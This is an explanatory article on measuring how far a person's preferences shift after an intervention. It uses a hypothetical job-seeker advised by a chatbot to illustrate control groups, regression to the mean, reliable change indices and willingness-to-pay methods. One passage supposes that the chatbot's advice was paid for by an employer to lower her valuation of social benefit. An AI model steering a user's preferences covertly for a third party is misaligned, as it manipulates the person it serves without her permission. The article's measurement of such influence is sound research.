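# Measuring how much a person's preferences shift after an intervention

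## What a preference shift is and what measuring it requires

A preference shift is a change in how a person ranks or weighs outcomes. Advertisers try to cause such changes, therapists and teachers often cause them, and weeks of conversation with an AI chatbot may cause them too. Measuring a shift requires a scale for comparing the person's preferences before and after the intervention, and a way to estimate what they would have preferred without it. Most of what is known about the scale comes from economics and philosophy, while the estimation methods come from the statistics of clinical and educational trials.

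### Ana's four job offers

Ana is an invented job-seeker choosing between four offers. She cares about monthly pay, free hours per week, and how much good the job does for other people, which she scores in points of social benefit. At first, $100 of monthly pay is worth 1 to her, a weekly free hour is worth 2, and a point of social benefit is worth 3. She then talks the decision over with a chatbot for eight weeks. Afterwards, she values pay and free time as before, but a point of social benefit is worth only 1 to her.

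| Offer | Pay ($100s) | Free hours | Social benefit | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 2 | 66 | 62 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 8 | 74 | 58 |
| C | 34 | 14 | 3 | 71 | 65 |
| D | 45 | 5 | 1 | 58 | 56 |

Offer B, for instance, scores 30 + (2 × 10) + (3 × 8) = 74 before the advice and 30 + (2 × 10) + (1 × 8) = 58 after it. Although the jobs have not changed, Ana's first choice moves from B to C, and B drops to third place.

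The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as Ana preferring B to C. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Ana's, for example, gives B 74 and C 71. The preference comes first, and the numbers only represent it. Nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should keep to comparisons.

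Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the word "preference" much more broadly, for any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking. The definition suits their aim of gathering several disciplines into a new field they call Preference Science, but it is too broad for measurement because a liking can change while every comparison stays the same. Psychologists call the liking of a single thing an attitude, which Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define as a person's general evaluation of a target entity. Ana's warm feeling about offer B is an attitude. If she came to feel warmer about all four offers by the same amount, her attitudes would have changed but her preferences among the offers would not.

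Values are broader than either. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes them as desirable goals that apply across situations and that each person ranks by importance. Ana, for example, thinks helping others matters more than earning well. In Milton Rokeach's older theory, summarised in *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023), everybody holds the same 36 values and people differ only in how they rank them. In this theory, a person whose values change only reweights the values they already had, as in Ana's example. But her lower weight on social benefit has so far appeared in only one job decision. It would be value drift, a lasting preference shift in the broad priorities that guide many of a person's choices, only if it persisted and also appeared in other choices, such as how she votes or what she gives to charity.

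A belief, finally, is the state of taking something to be true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). For example, Ana believes that offer B deserves 8 points for social benefit. Beliefs make preferences harder to measure. Suppose the chatbot had left Ana's weights alone but persuaded her that B deserves only 5 points. B would then score 65, and she would rank the offers C, A, B, D, the same order that her changed weight produces. Her ranking would change even though what she wants from a job stayed the same, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence beyond the ranking.

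Ana's function is simpler than most people's preferences. Adding up separate scores for pay, time and benefit assumes that the value of each doesn't depend on the others, so an extra free hour is worth the same to her at $3,000 a month as at $4,500. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that people have such weights before they are asked for them. They think people construct their preferences when they choose, and that how the question is asked influences the result. Tormala and Rucker report a similar dispute about attitudes, where the general view is now that people can store at least some of them in memory. If Ana made up her weights on the spot both times, part of the difference between the two occasions would come from the questions.

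### Rankings and amounts

An ordinal utility function represents only the order of a person's preferences. Before the advice, Ana ranks the offers B, C, A, D, and the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 represent that ranking as well as 74, 71, 66, 58 do. The order is enough to predict which job she takes.

A ranking is a poor measure of a preference shift. B and C tie when Ana's weight on social benefit is 2.4. If the weight falls from 3 to 2.5, her ranking stays the same, but a further fall to 2.3, less than half as large, leads her to choose a different employer. Someone who recorded only her ranking would miss the larger shift and detect only the smaller one.

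A cardinal utility function also carries information about the distances between options. Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed measuring those distances by asking people about lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The questioner varies the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is then 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, but choosing them fixes all the other utilities. The method assumes that people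 judge a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their chances.

The ratio of two differences in utility stays the same under every permissible change of scale. Before the advice, offer A (66) is exactly halfway between D (58) and B (74), so Ana should be indifferent between A for certain and a coin toss between B and D. Doubling all her utilities and adding 10 leaves A halfway. Replacing them with 4, 3, 2 and 1 preserves their order but puts A only a third of the way from D to B, which wrongly implies that she would prefer the coin toss.

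Calling one shift "twice as large" as another requires this second kind of scale. Ana's weight fell from 3 to 1. Had it fallen only to 2, C would still have become her first choice, but B would have come second instead of third. The rankings don't justify calling the actual fall twice as large as the hypothetical one, because second place and third place are not amounts.

Even on a cardinal scale, two people's preferences don't show whether a unit of utility is the same size for both. They can have identical preferences over the three cities, including lotteries, when one would love to live in Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. The same problem arises when comparing Ana in January with Ana in March. Her 74 for offer B can be compared with her later 58 only because $100 of pay counts as 1 both times, which is a convenient convention. If all three of her weights had doubled,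 every number in the table would have doubled too, but she would have made the same choices.

### What would have happened anyway

Ana's weight fell during the eight weeks she used a chatbot. In those weeks she was also looking for work, and perhaps worrying about rent and talking to friends who earn more than she does. The chatbot's effect on her is the difference between her weight now and the weight she would have had without it, and nobody can observe the second. *Description, prediction and causation*, a methods paper on the study of child and adolescent development, describes this as the basic problem of causal research, because each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and only one of them happens.

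Researchers avoid this problem by studying groups. They randomly assign people to receive the intervention or to join a control group, which makes the two groups alike on average at the start. Ordinary events in the following weeks then affect both groups. The change in the control group estimates natural drift, the change in preferences that would have happened without the intervention. Subtracting this drift from the change in the intervention group gives the attributable shift.

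In a hypothetical trial, half of 200 job-seekers like Ana get the chatbot. The average weight on social benefit falls from 3.0 to 2.2 in the chatbot group and from 3.0 to 2.8 in the control group. Natural drift is −0.2, so the attributable shift is −0.8 − (−0.2) = −0.6. A company that had followed only its own users would have reported −0.8. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a review of trial designs in nutrition, explains that a before-and-after change in a single group shows only that something changed over time. The season, the participants' expectations and measurement error can all contribute. The review also warns against the subtler mistake of concluding that the treatment worked because the change was statistically significant in the treated group but not in the control group; the two groups have to be compared directly.

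The shift attributable to the chatbot's advice is always relative to what the control group does during the eight weeks. People who chat with the same system about cooking partly share the treated group's expectation that advice will change them, whereas people who get no chatbot do not.

An attributable shift of −0.6 means little to someone who has never seen Ana's scale, and other studies will use other scales. Researchers therefore divide it by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average. The result is the standardised effect:

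d = [(chatbot group after − chatbot group before) − (control group after − control group before)] ÷ standard deviation

If the job-seekers' weights had a standard deviation of 1.2 at the start, d is −0.6 ÷ 1.2 = −0.5, so the chatbot moved the average by half the typical spread between people. *Group Psychosocial Interventions Following Acquired Brain Injury* and *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, meta-analyses that pool the results of many trials, both use the standard deviation from before the intervention, combined across the two groups. The brain-injury meta-analysis does so because the intervention cannot have influenced that standard deviation.

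Dividing by a different standard deviation can change d a great deal, so a reported d is nearly impossible to interpret unless the standard deviation is named. *Tipping the Fencesitters*, a study of how a short lesson affected Swiss student teachers' view of the safety of HPV vaccination, reports d = 0.49, using the standard deviations from both before and after the lesson. Using only the standard deviation from before, the same data give 1.17. Part of the gap arises because the analysis used a subsample selected by its initial answers. Those answers varied less than the whole sample's, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger d.

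The averages used in d also require more than a ranking. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, 2 and 4 average 3, while 0 and 5 average 2.5, so the first pair has the higher average. If the numbers show only order, anyone may relabel the 5 as 10, which raises the second pair's average to 5 and reverses the result. Averaging across people further requires that a unit mean the same for each of them. In the imagined trial, the unit is $100 of monthly pay, which presumably matters more to a job-seeker in debt than to one with savings.

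### One person and the average

A group's attributable shift of −0.6 can arise in very different ways. The chatbot may have shifted all 100 users by −0.6, or it may have shifted 30 of them by −2 and the other 70 not at all. *Statistics for Evaluating Pre-post Change* quotes earlier researchers on this ambiguity and on a more troubling possibility, that an intervention affects every person but the average hardly moves because the effects run in opposite directions. A chatbot that made half its users more devoted to social benefit and half less so could produce a d of zero.

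The average effect holds for each individual only if the effect is the same for everybody, which is unlikely for something like career advice. The trial therefore can't establish how much the chatbot changed Ana's preferences. Her weight fell by 2, and if she would have drifted by −0.2 without the chatbot, like the average member of the control group, the chatbot accounts for −1.8. But she might have been about to change her mind anyway. A trial in which each participant gets either the chatbot or nothing can estimate the average effect well but is poorly suited to identifying which individuals responded. Someone with only Ana's two sets of answers must also consider whether measurement error alone could have produced the difference.

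### Size and permissibility

We cannot determine from this arithmetic whether Ana was wronged. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general, permissible preference change and manipulation by how the change came about and whom it serves. People have preferences about their own preferences (meta-preferences), as when someone wishes to be rid of a prejudice. They also have preferences about the processes that form their preferences, and Franklin and colleagues think there is strong reason to want processes that are not manipulative, that have the person's best interest in mind and that help with the person's own goals. Learning and deliberate work on one's character meet this standard, but subliminal influence and induced addiction do not. Following the philosopher Ben Colburn, they argue that people who are unaware of the process cannot correctly understand why they want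 what they now want.

However, awareness may not be enough to make a change acceptable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), which deals with the software that selects what users see online, describes manipulation as deliberate change by an outside party without the target's permission. It says a person can be manipulated even while fully understanding how the manipulation works. If that is right, whether a change in Ana's priorities is acceptable depends more on her permission than on a notice telling her that the chatbot may influence them.

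Ana's weight could have fallen from 3 to 1 because she asked the chatbot to help her work out whether her devotion to good causes was really her parents' idea, or equally because the firm behind offer C paid for the advice. Her utility functions before and after would be the same in either case, so any measure of the distance between them would give the same result. A small shift could also come from paid advice, since an adviser who wanted Ana to choose C would have needed to lower her weight only to 2.3.

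Whether the change left Ana better off depends on which weights are used to judge it. C gives her 3 units less utility than B by her old weights, but 7 units more by her new ones. Many theories of welfare use idealised preferences instead, the ones Ana would have with full information and enough time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions is already a matter of meta-preference, since some people feel that their truest wants emerge in the heat of the moment. They leave the question of when a change is acceptable to the science they are calling for, and don't say how large a shift must be to become objectionable.

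## Separating a real shift from noise and natural drift

Before the advice, Ana would have given up $300 of monthly pay for one more point of social benefit. Afterwards she would have given up only $100, a fall of $200. But if someone had repeated the first question the next morning, she might have said $340 or $250 instead of $300 without having changed her mind. The $200 fall may therefore include inconsistency in her answers as well as natural drift and the chatbot's influence. Inconsistency is a bigger problem when measuring a single person than a large group.

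In a controlled trial, researchers ask everyone for their price before drawing lots for who gets the chatbot, so that nobody's first answer can depend on their group. Eight weeks later they put the same questions to both groups. For the 200 job-seekers, the natural drift was −$20 and the attributable shift was −$60. Researchers keep people in their assigned group even if they hardly opened the chatbot, because those who keep using it probably differ from those who give up. Subtracting the natural drift doesn't correct the result if many people in one group stop answering. For instance, users who dislike being steered might leave, and the remaining ones would no longer be comparable with the controls.

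### What goes wrong without a control group

Research on natural disasters shows how hard it is to interpret a change in preferences without a baseline and a comparison group. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, list thirteen studies of how floods, earthquakes and similar events affect people's willingness to take risks. Five found that disasters make people more cautious, six found the opposite, and two found no effect or no consistent one. Researchers usually have no measurements from before the disaster, and control groups are hard to find because disasters affect populations differently. The conflicting results may reflect real differences between disasters or noise.

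Answering a question once can change how people answer it the second time, which psychologists call a practice effect. Chuang and Schechter used data from economic games that rural Paraguayans played in 2002 and that some of them played again in later years. In one of the 2002 games, players bet money on the roll of a die. There is weak evidence that players made about 0.2 more risky choices, out of five, in 2007 for each extra point they had rolled. Yet the lucky players took no more risk in real life, for example in how many different crops they planted. In another game, players could send money to an anonymous partner, who received triple the amount and could return some of it. One man who had sent everything and got nothing back told a researcher five years later that he had learned his lesson. Chuang and Schechter think that such players learned about the games without changing their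 preferences. Ana might likewise name a lower price the second time because she now understands the question better. Controls who answer the same questions twice get the same practice, so subtracting their average change from that of the treated group removes the practice effect.

Regression to the mean is less intuitive. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, describe it as natural variation that looks like real change, because measurements closer to the average tend to follow unusually large or small ones. Suppose that a new and larger group of job-seekers has an average price of $300 for a point of social benefit, with a standard deviation of $150. Answers eight weeks apart correlate at 0.7 when nothing has happened to change them. A company now invites only the idealists, whose first answers were around $600. Some of them really do value social benefit that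 highly. Others have a more ordinary price and happened to answer high that day, which they are unlikely to do again. The best prediction of the second answer shrinks the distance from the average in proportion to the correlation, a correction that *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of health research, found in several equivalent versions:

expected second answer = 300 + 0.7 × (600 − 300) = $510

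The idealists' average falls by $90 although nobody's preferences have changed. If natural drift takes off another $20 and the chatbot $60, the total fall is $170, nearly three times the chatbot's real effect. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns against attributing the whole change to the programme when there is no equivalent comparison group. If the company drew its controls from the same pool of idealists, their average would fall by $110, and subtracting that would recover the $60. If it drew them from job-seekers in general, their average would fall by only $20, and the company would attribute a $150 fall to the chatbot.

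Ana's first answer was $300, exactly the average, so regression to the mean gives no reason to expect a fall in her case.

### How large one person's change has to be

Ordinary inconsistency could still explain Ana's $200. Psychotherapists have the same problem with individual patients, and *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) describes the usual way to handle it.

The derivation treats each answer as a true price plus a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true prices and to each other, the variance of the answers (their standard deviation squared) is the variance of the true prices plus the variance of the errors. Anything that two rounds of answers have in common must come from the true prices, so the test-retest reliability r is the true prices' share of the variance. The errors make up the remaining 1 − r. Taking the square root turns this share back into dollars:

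standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r) = 150 × √0.3 ≈ $82

A before-and-after difference contains two such errors. Their variances add, which multiplies the standard error by √2:

standard error of a difference = √2 × 82 ≈ $116

This is how widely the differences would spread if nobody had changed at all. The reliable change index divides a person's change by it:

reliable change index = (after − before) ÷ standard error of a difference = (100 − 300) ÷ 116 = −1.72

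Jacobson and Truax count a change as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below -1.96, because error alone would produce such a value less than 5% of the time. Ana's fall does not reach the cut-off. If the errors are normally distributed, about one in twelve people who had not changed would show a difference at least as large as hers. In Jacobson and Truax's example, a hypothetical patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error of the difference is 4.74, so the index is 3.16, well above the cut-off.

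The √2 is easy to forget. According to the web page *Reliable change criterion calculator*, Jacobson and two colleagues left it out of the first version of the index in 1984. Christensen and Mendoza added it two years later. Without it, Ana would have scored −2.43 and counted as changed. Another variant, by Chelune and colleagues, allows for practice effects by first subtracting the average change of an untreated group, so Ana's −$200 becomes −$180 and her index −1.55. *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index* compares the competing calculations.

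Ana's preferences may still have changed, but her questionnaire is too coarse to tell. Her price would have had to fall by $228, to $72, for the index to count the change as reliable. Jacobson and Truax also required patients to end up within the range of healthy people, or closer to it than to the range of other patients. This requirement has no obvious equivalent for preferences, because nobody can say what a healthy price for social benefit would be.

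Applying the index to everyone in a trial and counting the people who changed is a poor way to find out whom the intervention affected. Suppose that 500 job-seekers get the chatbot and 500 don't, that drift lowers everyone's price by $20, and that the chatbot lowers every user's price by exactly $60 more. About 51 users would then show a reliable fall, against about 18 controls. The chatbot had the same effect on all 500 users, and those 51 differ from the rest only in their measurement error. An alarm triggered by every reliable change would also go off for the 18 or so controls, who never used the chatbot.

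A group's average change is far more precise than one person's, because errors that push some answers up and others down mostly cancel. For a group of 500, the error of the average change is $116 ÷ √500, or about $5, and the difference between two such groups has an error of about $7. An attributable shift of −$60 is therefore eight times its error, while Ana's much larger fall is less than twice hers. The $7 is a minimum, because real people also drift by different amounts. Errors cancel only when changes keep their plus or minus sign. Distances have no sign and noise pushes them upwards, so averaging does not remove its effect.

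### How consistently people answer

The conclusion about Ana depends heavily on the assumed reliability of 0.7. With a reliability of 0.77, the same fall would have counted as a real shift. The most extensive evidence on what reliability to expect comes from research on risk preference, people's willingness to take risks.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, and 109 of those adults repeated the whole set six months later. The average retest correlation was 0.68 for questions about how willing people are to take risks, 0.65 for questions about actual risky habits (such as smoking), and 0.46 for behavioural tasks (mostly gambles and games with real money). A general risk score, which summarises what the measures have in common, had a retest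 correlation of 0.85.

The low figure for tasks challenges the view, held by many economists, that what people say is unreliable and only choices with real stakes reveal what they want. Newer work challenges that view further. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 risk measures from 579,114 respondents. Its model separates random error from gradual change and estimates reliability at 0.61 for stated willingness to take risks, 0.60 for habits and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Among habits, reliability ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behaviour. Measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions.

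The table applies some of these figures to Ana, keeping the standard deviation at $150. The figures come from risk measures, and willingness to pay has its own retest data, but they show how much the results depend on the instrument.

| Reliability | Basis | Error of a difference | Size of Ana's index | Smallest reliable fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | General risk score (Frey and colleagues) | $82 | 2.43 | $161 |
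| 0.70 | Assumed for Ana | $116 | 1.72 | $228 |
| 0.61 | Stated willingness (Bagaïni and colleagues) | $132 | 1.51 | $260 |
| 0.46 | Behavioural tasks (Frey and colleagues) | $156 | 1.28 | $306 |
| 0.25 | Behavioural tasks (Bagaïni and colleagues) | $184 | 1.09 | $360 |

With either figure for behavioural tasks, the value Ana places on social benefit could fall by $300, to zero, and the change would still not count as reliable.

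There is less evidence on other preferences. In the studies with at least 100 participants that Chuang and Schechter reviewed, retest correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk preference and from 0.09 to 0.68 for time preference (roughly, how patient people are about money). They found only one study of that size on social preferences, such as generosity and cooperation, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.28 for 196 people in Vietnam over six years. Social preferences are the closest of these to Ana's weight on social benefit. The true correlations may be lower, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up the result or get it published.

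In Chuang and Schechter's own data from Paraguay, answers about trust in fellow villagers correlated at 0.53 between 2007 and 2009, and answers about patience at 0.43. Answers to identical questions about hypothetical lotteries correlated at only −0.06, and the sums people gave away anonymously at −0.11. These comparisons rest on fewer than 50 people each, but some respondents evidently misunderstood the lotteries. Even after a second explanation, 19% in 2007 and 27% in 2009 preferred a certain 50,000 guaraníes to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. Risk aversion can't explain that choice, because the gamble never pays less than the certain amount. Excluding these people did not raise the correlation, but half the sample had five years of schooling or less, so confusion may have been more widespread than this one question shows. A reliability figure from volunteers in Basel is probably a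 poor guide to how consistently such a group would answer.

Retest correlations also miss any drift that everyone shares. If every job-seeker's price fell by $20, the correlation would not change. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2018), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, report remarkably high aggregate stability for six survey measures between 2013 and 2015. This suggests little shared drift, but individuals could still have moved in opposite directions. When people's preferences change by different amounts, the correlation falls, and the formula for the standard error treats those real changes as noise. Using a six-month correlation to judge an eight-week change therefore probably overstates the error.

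### When the average hides opposite movements

Opposite shifts cancel out in the average, but they make the individual changes more spread out. Suppose the chatbot raises the price of half its users by $150 and lowers the price of the other half by $150. In the control group the changes vary only through measurement error, with a variance of 116², or about 13,500. In the chatbot group the effects add a variance of their own:

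13,500 + 150² = 36,000

The standard deviation of the changes is now $190 instead of $116, and the ratio of the variances is 2.7. If the chatbot had the same effect on everybody, it would shift the whole group without spreading it out, and the ratio would be about 1.

Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, point out that unequal variances imply that the effect differs between people, but the effect can also differ when the variances are equal. For example, if the chatbot pushed people against their existing drift, the two movements could offset each other and leave the spread unchanged.

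Uneven effects can also narrow the spread of people's final answers. In *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis of Differences*, Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a trial of online therapy for depression in which 210 of 297 patients completed the four-month follow-up. Depression scores had a standard deviation of 11.2 in the therapy group and 13.5 among patients still on the waiting list, a variance ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.0). The therapy seems to have helped the most depressed patients most, which brought the scores closer together. Similarly, if a chatbot moved every job-seeker's true price 40% of the way towards the average, the standard deviation of the final answers would fall from $150 to $111, while that of the changes would rise from $116 to $127. Because the average would stay at $300, it makes sense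 to compare both spreads.

The test needs a lot of people. If the opposite shifts are $60 each way instead of $150, the expected variance ratio is only 1.27. With 100 people per group, chance alone usually produces ratios between about 0.67 and 1.49, so a trial of that size would normally miss the effect. With 500 per group, the upper limit drops to 1.19. Mills and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations and recommend pooling several trials.

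A difference in variance can also have more ordinary causes. People rarely name a price below zero, so answers bunch near zero when the average falls. One group may lose more of its extreme members than the other, or some users may never open the chatbot. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* therefore treats the comparison as a screening test, not as proof that responses differ. Whether an effect varies between people also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ding and colleagues give the example of job training that raises everyone's earnings by the same amount, and so by different percentages. Conversely, a chatbot that cut every price by 20% would have an effect that varied in dollars, taking $120 off a price of $600 and $20 off a price of $100.

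The textbook test for comparing variances also misleads when scores don't follow a normal distribution. To avoid this, Ding and colleagues first assume that the effect is the same for everyone and remove it from the data. They then randomly reassign people to the two groups many times and count how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. Because the true average effect is unknown, they repeat this for a range of plausible values and keep the result that least supports the conclusion that the effect varies. Using data from a large trial of Head Start, the American preschool programme, they found that children's responses varied by more than age, home language and starting skills could explain.

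Even a clear result doesn't show that anyone moved the opposite way. An average of −$60 could come from 30% of users shifting by −$200 and the rest not shifting at all. It could also come from half the users shifting by −$152 and half by +$32, which would add almost the same variance but mean that half the users value social benefit more than before. Newer methods can sometimes distinguish such cases. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) derives confidence intervals for the largest and smallest individual effects, and *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) extends this line of work on the whole distribution of effects, relying only on the random assignment. If the interval for the largest effect were entirely above zero and the interval for the smallest entirely below it, that would show that the chatbot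 had moved people both ways.

Opposite shifts may be rarer than people suppose, at least in attitudes. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments to look for backlash, where information that contradicts people's views makes them hold those views more strongly. They found no evidence of it, even under conditions that should favour it in theory. They later corrected the published standard deviations for each treatment group, which a coding error had made inaccurate, but their conclusions did not change. Weeks of conversation may have different effects from a single exposure to information, though, because a chatbot can give each user different advice.

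## Willingness to pay as a measure of the shift

The $300 and $100 that Ana named for a point of social benefit are her willingness to pay, the most money she would give up for that improvement. Donaldson (2011), in *Willingness to Pay*, traces the idea to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who in 1844 was assessing whether another bridge over the Seine was worth building. Dupuit measured a thing's utility by the greatest sacrifice each person would make to get it.

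Measuring a shift in dollars shows directly how it affects a decision. Offer B was worth $300 a month more to Ana than offer C before the advice, and $700 a month less afterwards. The two jobs are equally attractive at $240 a point, so the −$60 shift that the chatbot caused in the trial of 200 job-seekers would be just enough to leave someone with Ana's original priorities undecided.

Now suppose that in a second trial the average user's price falls as far as Ana's did, from $300 to $100, while the control group's falls from $300 to $280:

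attributable shift = (100 − 300) − (280 − 300) = −200 − (−20) = −$180

If the starting standard deviation is again $150, d is −1.2. The accuracy of the subtraction depends on the four averages in it. Economists can infer some prices from spending records, but people don't buy points of social benefit, so researchers have to ask for a price or set up choices that imply one.

### Making the true price the best answer

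If a researcher asked Ana the most she would pay and then charged her that amount, she would have a reason to name less than $300. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, removes this motive by drawing the price at random. Ana first bids the most she would pay. If her bid is at least as high as the drawn price, she gets the extra point of benefit and pays the drawn price, which may be well below her bid. Otherwise, she gets nothing and pays nothing.

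Suppose the point is worth $300 to her and every price from $0 to $600 is equally likely. Bidding $400 instead of $300 makes a difference only when the price falls between the two, and then she overpays, for example by giving up $350 for something worth $300. Bidding $200 makes a difference only when the price falls between $200 and $300, and then she misses a bargain. A bid of $300 avoids both mistakes. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) gives the formal version of the rule, from which the average gain follows. For a true value v, a bid b and a highest possible price H, it is:

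expected gain = (v × b − b² ÷ 2) ÷ H

The average gain is largest when the bid b equals the true value v, and any other bid reduces it by (b − v)² ÷ 2H. Missing by $100 would cost Ana about $8 a month, while missing by $20 would cost only 33 cents.

That may be one reason why the procedure performs poorly when researchers know the right answer. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, gave 150 laboratory participants a virtual object to sell by this procedure. Half knew they would receive 60 tokens if they kept the object, and the other half 30, so those were the best amounts to ask for. Only 13% of the first group and 5% of the second did so. The average requests were 73 and 54 tokens. By the formula above, asking 54 tokens for an object worth 30 loses about 3 tokens on average, or about 3 euro cents.

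The true gap between the groups was 30 tokens, but the measured gap was 19. Späth concludes that the procedure suits comparisons better than exact valuations. A real fall in willingness to pay would still appear as a fall, but if the measurement shrank it by the same proportion, the change measured in Ana's trial would be about −$113 instead of −$180. Participants who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to answer correctly, so better explanations and practice rounds might help.

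### Inferring the price from choices

In a discrete choice experiment, people never name a price. They choose repeatedly between described options, for instance a job with 4 points of social benefit at $3,600 a month and one with 5 points at $3,300. A statistical model then finds the weights that best explain the choices. The usual model is the logit:

probability of choosing job 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (V₁ − V₂)))

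V₁ and V₂ are the utilities of the two jobs, and s describes how consistently Ana chooses. She picks almost at random when s is near zero and nearly always takes the job with the higher utility when s is large. Before the advice, B's utility is 3 units higher than C's, so she would choose B 82% of the time if s were 0.5 and 68% if it were 0.25.

The choices reveal only the weights multiplied by s. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, show how researchers who overlook this misinterpret their own estimates. If Ana were tired during the second survey, all her estimated weights would shrink, as if she had stopped caring about everything. Dividing the weight on social benefit by the weight on $100 of pay removes the problem, because s appears in both:

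willingness to pay = (s × 3) ÷ (s × 1) × $100 = $300

| What has changed | Weight on $100 | Weight on a free hour | Weight on a benefit point | Price of a free hour | Price of a benefit point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (s = 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | $200 | $300 |
| Ana chooses half as consistently | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | $200 | $300 |
| She cares less about social benefit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | $200 | $100 |
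| She cares half as much about money | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 | $400 | $600 |

The last row shows the ratio's main weakness. If Ana inherited some money and $100 came to matter half as much to her, every price would double. A researcher who had priced only social benefit would report that she had become twice as idealistic. Pricing several things guards against this mistake, because if all the prices move by the same proportion, the value of money has probably changed. In Ana's case, the price of a benefit point fell by two thirds while the price of a free hour stayed at $200, so a change in the value of money can't be the explanation.

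Anything that multiplies all the weights cancels out of the ratio, even if the researcher wanted to study it. The Choice Modelling Academy's training slides, *WTP space* (2025), describe a model in which income multiplies the whole of utility. Income then seems to have no effect on what travellers would pay to save time, purely because of how the modeller wrote the formula. Separating consistency from taste is also harder than the table suggests, because the parameter meant to capture differences in consistency between people also picks up every other source of correlation among their weights (Hess and Train, 2017).

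Dividing by the weight on money causes a further problem when that weight is uncertain. Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, simulated a ratio of two weights that were both estimated at 1 and both just statistically significant. The standard deviation of the ratio was 0.82 after 100 random draws and 12,770 after 100 million. The ratio has no defined standard deviation, because some draws put the weight on money almost at zero, which makes the price extremely large. The median stayed close to 0.97. They propose writing the weight on money as an exponential, which is always positive. This gives a finite confidence interval, though the estimated price can still be enormous for a person who hardly responds to cost. The attributable shift combines four of these ratios, so it needs a large sample or a precisely estimated weight on money.

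The choice of method also depends on whether the aim is to measure one person's shift or a group's. Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income*, review both approaches and find that asking directly about price is efficient for studying individuals, whereas choice experiments generally distinguish only between groups. A choice experiment could therefore establish the −$180 quite well and still reveal little about Ana.

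### A trial that asked for the same price four times

Joining a trial might change what people are willing to pay. Van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024) tested this in *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, using a trial in which dental patients in Scotland and northeast England were randomly assigned to be offered no, one or two professional cleanings a year. Patients marked on a card the most they would pay for a cleaning, from £0 to £75, before learning which group they were in and again after one, two and three years. Of 1,877 recruits, 909 answered all four times.

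Average willingness to pay was about £20 and hardly changed. It was £0.33 below its starting level after one year, £0.09 above it after two and £0.22 above it after three, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The separate groups changed slightly more. Patients offered one cleaning a year were willing to pay £1.36 (6.6%) less after the first year, but had almost returned to their starting price by the third. Patients offered two cleanings were willing to pay £1.09 more after three years.

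That last change is statistically significant within its own group, but finding the shift attributable to the intervention requires a comparison with patients offered no cleanings. Their price moved by −£0.31, so the difference is £1.40, or about 7% of the starting price. When van der Pol and colleagues compared the two groups' prices directly in the third year, the gap could easily have been due to chance. They suspect that any effect came from disappointment at being allocated so few cleanings, because the patients already knew the treatment well. Patients in every group could also ask for extra cleanings or buy them privately, which would have made the groups more alike.

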